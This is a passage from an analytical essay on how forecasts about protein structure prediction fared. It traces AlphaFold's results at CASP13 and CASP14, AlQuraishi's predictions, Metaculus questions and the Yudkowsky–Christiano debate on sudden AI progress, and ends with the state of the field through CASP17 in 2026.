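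Many of the remaining problems involved proteins in contact with other proteins. Kryshtafovych and colleagues linked several of the poorer models to such interactions, which the methods of 2018 could not handle. For instance, two chains may fold around each other into shapes that neither would have alone. Since most proteins work as part of larger complexes, this seriously limited what the organisers meant by "solved".

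### "What just happened?"

At least one researcher at the meeting asked AlQuraishi this question in exactly these words, and he thought most of the academics he spoke to felt the same way. The raw results had come out two days before, and he arrived feeling melancholy. He said his colleagues first feared that DeepMind had outsmarted them with a brilliant insight, then felt relieved that its ideas were not so different from their own, and finally played down its success as the product of Alphabet's money.

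Predictors had spent years trying to make crystallographers unnecessary, and they now feared for their own careers. AlQuraishi wrote that the large groups of Baker and Zhang had never intimidated him, because he felt ahead of them on new ideas, but that DeepMind's arrival made him reconsider whether to stay in the field. He found the same concern almost everywhere, especially among younger scientists.

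Crystallographers had less immediate cause for concern, since the models were still well short of experimental accuracy. Staff at ALS-ENABLE, which supports structural biology at an X-ray facility in Berkeley, joked in their *Report from CASP13* that they hoped their beamlines would not "go out of business any time soon". They were also impressed by how accurate prediction had become.

Specialists differed in how surprised they were. Abriata and Dal Peraro were excited but saw the round as a second leap, after one in 2016. Xu said in Scientific American's 2020 article *DeepMind’s AI Makes Gigantic Leap in Solving Protein Structures* that AlphaFold's 2018 approach had been broadly similar to those of other teams using AI. He had an interest in saying so because he had developed the closest rival method, but the technical record largely supports him. Foldit called the result "an incredible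 achievement" but considered structure prediction still far from solved.

AlQuraishi's harshest comments were about institutions. He called the result "a serious indictment of academic science", because dozens of groups with perhaps a few hundred researchers had lost to a team of about ten. He blamed secrecy above all. Groups guarded their methods until each CASP ended, so the field shared its best ideas only once every two years, while DeepMind's researchers could share theirs continually. Academic laboratories also had almost no well-paid software engineers, whom he considered essential to training large networks. He wanted groups to publish methods and code between rounds and test them on shared datasets, one of which, ProteinNet, he had built.

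The secrecy argument is the more persuasive part of this charge, since Xu and Zhang had complementary strengths and did not combine them. The claim that DeepMind thoroughly beat everyone is harder to reconcile with AlQuraishi's own graph, which shows the runner-up keeping pace with the trend. The academic system may be inefficient even if it is advancing at its recent rate, but losing to a faster newcomer does not alone prove that it is.

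He criticized drug companies even more harshly. Protein structure matters far more to their business than to Alphabet's, yet an outsider with almost no experience in molecular science had made the advance before they did. He asked readers to imagine a drug company winning the leading image-recognition contest while technology companies barely noticed. He thought this would be absurd because technology companies fund broad basic research, while drug companies had cut theirs back to work on particular drugs. He admitted that he had long made this complaint. His evidence was mainly that he knew people across the industry and had seen no sign of secret prediction programs, which outsiders can't easily check.

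Xu replied in the comments under the post, and AlQuraishi added a note at the top recommending Xu's points as "well worth reading". The published letter leaves out the criticism of universities and drug companies. Two years later, in *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14*, AlQuraishi wrote that the first post had brought him undeserved attention and made him the spokesperson for a field too large and diverse for him to represent. His account of the mood at CASP13 is the fullest there is, but it reflects the conversations of one competitor.

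Biologists could not use AlphaFold themselves after the meeting. AlQuraishi reported that DeepMind had no plans to release the source code and was unlikely to open a public prediction server soon, though it seemed willing to consider one. But he found the team generally open about its method and keen for others to build on it, and DeepMind had promised a paper. By autumn 2019, Kryshtafovych and colleagues reported that several academic groups were building servers to give other researchers access to the new methods.

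## Forecasts made after CASP13 and how they turned out

In *AlphaFold @ CASP13*, his account of the 2018 results, AlQuraishi wrote that the average GDT_TS in free modelling might reach about 85 in two more rounds, in 2022, if predictors kept up the pace AlphaFold had just set. He would then consider the problem of predicting a protein's overall shape solved. But he saw "no real reason to believe" that the trend would continue without new conceptual breakthroughs. Experimenters were not producing new structures at an increasing rate, so waiting for more training data would not help. He also suspected that people had left the meeting too optimistic, because DeepMind's entry into the field was a one-time event.

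Later in the post he sounded more hopeful. He wrote that something like a solution was "conceivable within ~5 years" and might come mainly from better engineering. That is hard to reconcile with the need for conceptual breakthroughs. He gave no probabilities for these forecasts.

He was more pessimistic about predicting a structure from a single sequence, without an alignment of its relatives, as researchers need to do for mutated or newly designed proteins. He saw no sign of real progress on this at CASP13 and thought the field "could just as well be 20 years out". He gave no date for reaching the accuracy that drug design needs, and doubted that anyone had made detectable progress towards it. He thought predicting how a protein moves as it folds was very far from solved.

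### AlphaFold 2 arrived early

At CASP14 in 2020, one round later, AlphaFold 2 had a median GDT_TS of 92.4 across all targets and 87.0 in free modelling.

AlQuraishi had forecast a mean, and a few very bad models can pull a mean well below the median. This hardly matters across all targets, because he reported in *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14* that only five of AlphaFold 2's 93 models scored below 70. For the mean to fall below 85, the 46 models under the median would have had to average less than about 77, which is unlikely when so few were poor. In free modelling, the category his forecast was about, the median was only two points above 85, so the mean could have been slightly above or below 85. Either way, DeepMind had reached or nearly reached the score he forecast in half the time he had allowed.

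The first AlphaFold averaged about 58 on the hardest targets, so reaching 85 by 2022 required gains of 13 or 14 points per round, compared with an average of roughly ten before 2018. AlphaFold 2 gained about 29 points in one round, measured from the 2018 mean to the 2020 median.

Some people on Twitter quoted the 2018 post as a successful prediction, and AlQuraishi corrected them. He had expected the typical error in the position of backbone atoms to fall to 4 ångströms by 2022, but AlphaFold 2 reduced it to 1.6 in 2020. He had not expected scores above 90 on most targets until the late 2020s, though he never published that estimate. When he heard that DeepMind was about to declare the problem solved, he still guessed that its median score was around 80. The second-placed group did about as well as his forecast implied. In 2018, the runner-up had also followed the trend, while DeepMind exceeded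 it.

In 2020 he recalled predicting a median between 70 and 90 for 2022, but his published forecast was much narrower, a mean of about 85.

AlphaFold 2 did best on 88 of 97 targets, whereas the 2018 system had done best on about a third. On some targets, the next best method scored about 20, no better than a random shape, while AlphaFold 2 scored almost 90. AlQuraishi had worried that 2020 might have been an easy year, but the organisers found its targets harder than those of the previous few rounds.

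DeepMind achieved this by redesigning the system. AlphaFold 2 works directly on the aligned sequences instead of relying on statistics about pairs of positions, and it repeatedly adjusts how much weight to give each sequence as its estimate of the structure improves. DeepMind also trained the system as a whole, from alignment to atomic coordinates, so training could use errors in the final structure to correct every earlier step. This avoids the contradictions that can arise from predicting distances separately. For example, separate predictions could place A 5 ångströms from B, B 5 from C, and A 20 from C, which is impossible.

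AlQuraishi had said that the trend would need new ideas to continue. The redesign provided them, but he had misjudged how soon they would come.

The organisers declared the problem solved for single protein chains. AlQuraishi agreed, with limits. He thought AlphaFold 2 could predict an ordinary single chain to within 3 or 4 ångströms more than 90 per cent of the time if it had related sequences to work from. He expected most of the remaining problems, including complexes of several proteins, to be engineering, meaning that specialists knew what was needed to solve them, even if the work proved harder than everything before it. The exception was the process of folding itself, which he thought might take five years to solve, or a hundred.

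### The record on Metaculus

A wider group made forecasts on Metaculus, a website that combines its users' forecasts into a single probability. On 8 December 2021 it opened a question about CASP15, *Will an Alphabet company win the general category for protein structure prediction* (2021). The 127 forecasters put the chance at 90 per cent, but the question resolved No a year later.

These forecasts were wrong because DeepMind did not enter CASP15. But the most successful groups there had built AlphaFold into their methods, according to Nature's *After AlphaFold*, and Yang Zhang told the journal that "everyone is using AlphaFold".

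In an essay for Metaculus, one forecaster foresaw that Alphabet might not enter and put its chance of winning at only 40 per cent, mainly because the company might prefer to show off its work on drugs or protein design elsewhere. The forecaster gave even odds that Alphabet would take part, which implies an 80 per cent chance of winning if it did. A 90 per cent forecast of a win makes sense only for someone at least 90 per cent sure that Alphabet would enter.

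An older question was whether there would be a breakthrough in accurately predicting protein structure before 2031. From early 2019 forecasters put the chance above 80 per cent. Metaculus' *Are We Surprised by AI Milestones?*, an essay written for a forecasting contest on the site, gives the threshold as a GDT score of 90 and AlphaFold 2's result as 87. The threshold presumably applies to free modelling, since AlphaFold 2's median over all targets was above 90. AlphaFold 2 therefore narrowly missed the threshold, and the question was still open in October 2025, with the forecast at 99 per cent.

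The essay's author concluded, too generously, that forecasters had not been surprised by progress on protein folding. A forecast of 80 per cent by 2031 covers six rounds of CASP, and a forecaster who thought each round equally likely to bring the breakthrough would have given 2020 a chance of only about 24 per cent. People who expected a breakthrough in the 2020s could still be surprised to see one, or very nearly one, in 2020. The author also admitted setting no standard for "surprise" beforehand.

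### An argument about sudden progress

The same Metaculus record came up in a dispute about how suddenly AI will advance. In September 2021 Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone, discussed the question online with Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who expects powerful AI to arrive more gradually than Yudkowsky does. Christiano had argued that before anyone builds an incredibly powerful AI, someone will build a slightly worse one with nearly as much impact.

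Yudkowsky thought AlphaFold 2 was evidence against this. In Yudkowsky and Christiano's (2021) transcript, he wrote that people who find such arguments convincing are the kind who get "caught flatfooted by AlphaGo and GPT-3 and AlphaFold 2". (AlphaGo is DeepMind's Go program, and GPT-3 is a language model from OpenAI.) He accepted that the first AlphaFold was a forerunner of the second, but only the second was good enough to start replacing other ways of determining structures. A steady improvement in the technology can therefore suddenly change what people can do with it. He added that AlphaFold 2's components might have precedents scattered around the field, but that only DeepMind knew how to combine them.

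One reader replied that forecasters on Metaculus, whose views tend to resemble Christiano's, had given a breakthrough good odds since early 2019. The same reader conceded that the timing had probably surprised the forecasters and that the data were too sparse to settle much. The reply weakens the charge that gradualists as a group failed to anticipate the breakthrough, but the forecast had a deadline of 2031, so it can't show that they expected one in 2020.

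Christiano had made no forecast about proteins to defend. He said he had no idea what AlphaFold 2 was good for or how many people worked on the problem, and guessed that its value was "pretty small". He would be surprised by a research programme whose results were worth far more than it cost, but not by a return of ten times the cost in a case picked because it had worked well. He also expected large jumps where people had invested little, for example when a large laboratory takes over a problem from a lone programmer.

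A week later, in a published conversation with Cotra and Yudkowsky, Christiano described the disagreement as one between "innovation" and "industry". He argued that new inventions can improve in leaps but start small, and that by the time they matter to the economy, many well-funded competitors are improving them in small steps. Big jumps therefore become "much much rarer" as a technology grows in importance. He also objected to Yudkowsky's method, saying that anyone who wants credit for events that surprised other people should state their predictions beforehand.

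The history of protein structure prediction partly supports Christiano. By AlQuraishi's account, drug companies had largely ignored the basic problem, so a well-funded newcomer had room to leap ahead. But this history also supports Yudkowsky's argument that major advances often come where too few people have invested to guarantee competition. Their main disagreement is about whether the most important steps in AI will happen in a crowded field or in a neglected part of one, and AlphaFold can't settle that.

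The best evidence for Yudkowsky is AlQuraishi's failed forecast. AlQuraishi knew the field, had plotted its progress and had already allowed for one leap by DeepMind, yet he was still off by about a decade on when most predictions would be accurate in detail. His later view of the 2018 result helps Yudkowsky less. In 2018 he called it an anomalous leap, but after CASP14 he judged that the first AlphaFold had been "within the bounds of the usual expectations of academic progress", only faster. By then he had a much larger jump to compare it with. On his figures, the case for sudden progress rests almost entirely on AlphaFold 2.

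### What happened up to 2026

In 2020 AlQuraishi remarked that DeepMind might win a Nobel Prize for AlphaFold 2. Demis Hassabis and John Jumper of DeepMind shared half of the 2024 chemistry prize, and David Baker received the other half for designing new proteins. The award also settled, as Yes, a Metaculus question on whether the people behind any version of AlphaFold would receive a Nobel by 2030. Christiano had guessed that AlphaFold 2 had little monetary value. His guess looks poor judged by the prize, but the Nobel committee was judging science.

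By 2024, predictors had little room left to improve on the task AlphaFold had entered in 2018. *CASP16 protein monomer structure prediction assessment*, the assessors' report on single proteins in that year's round, found that predictors had not missed the fold of any target domain. The assessors called fold prediction for single domains "nearly solved". The CASP13 organisers had used the stronger-sounding phrase "essentially solved", but for a narrower claim about much weaker results. The assessors still found errors in irregular stretches of the chain, in sequences that experimenters had cut short, and in proteins that change shape when they bind to another chain.

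AlQuraishi's forecast that the rest was engineering has had a mixed record. The accuracy of predicted complexes rose sharply at CASP15 in 2022, largely through methods built around AlphaFold 2, as he would have expected. Progress then slowed. CASP (2026), in the organisers' description of the latest round, reported that the 2024 results "suggest a performance plateau" and listed what deep learning still does badly:

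- Complexes of antibodies with their targets are a major area of failure.
- For RNA and other nucleic acids, deep learning is usually no better than older methods, and both fail badly when there is no related structure to copy.
- Membrane proteins, very large complexes and proteins with few known relatives remain difficult.

The organisers also want better methods for proteins that switch between several shapes. This is closer to the problem of motion, which AlQuraishi had said was very far from solved.

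In the undated essay *Coevolution took us here, but it's not enough*, the blogger couteiral saw the slowdown as a sign of a deeper problem. The blogger argued that a discovery on this scale normally leads to later work that far surpasses it, and that this had not happened in AI for proteins. Better predictions of protein complexes at CASP15 count against the strongest version of this claim, but the plateau the organisers described supports a milder one.

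CASP17 does not yet show whether the plateau has ended. Mao and Yang (2026) reported for the Xinhua news agency, in *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一*, that a team from Nankai University and the National Supercomputer Center in Tianjin came first in several categories, including single proteins and immune complexes, at the meeting in Rome in late November 2026. The team's system runs several prediction programs in parallel and selects among their models. The report gives rankings but no accuracy scores, and a team can come first even if predictions are no more accurate than at earlier CASPs.

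AlQuraishi's forecast of "20 years" for single sequences runs until 2038, but part of it already looks too pessimistic. ESMFold, which Meta released in 2022, needs only one sequence rather than an alignment because it is built on a language model trained on millions of proteins. In 2026 researchers used a newer tool, ESMFold2, to produce an open atlas that vastly enlarged the known protein universe (Callaway and Naddaf, 2026, *New protein-folding AI vastly expands on Alphafold's efforts*). But a language model still depends on evolution, because it learns from related proteins during training. It may still reveal little about a single mutation, which was AlQuraishi's main concern. In 2020 he also thought that AlphaFold 2 worked almost equally well however few relatives a protein had, which the organisers' list suggests was too optimistic.

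General-purpose AI also depends on information about related proteins. *Dream-Folding-Bench* (2026) tested whether coding agents, which write and run their own programs, could predict structures within a fixed time. They did reasonably well with access to sequence and structure databases and much worse without it. They were barely better than chance at picking the best of their own attempts. These agents are not specialised predictors, so their results don't show how well structures can be predicted from a single sequence.

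In 2018 AlQuraishi hoped that DeepMind's success would wake up the drug companies. Alphabet entered the business itself in 2021, when it set up Isomorphic Labs to work on drug discovery. But at CASP16, deep learning often fell short of experimental accuracy in predicting how small, drug-like molecules bind to proteins, especially when there were few similar cases to learn from. The field has therefore still not reliably reached the accuracy that AlQuraishi said drug designers need.
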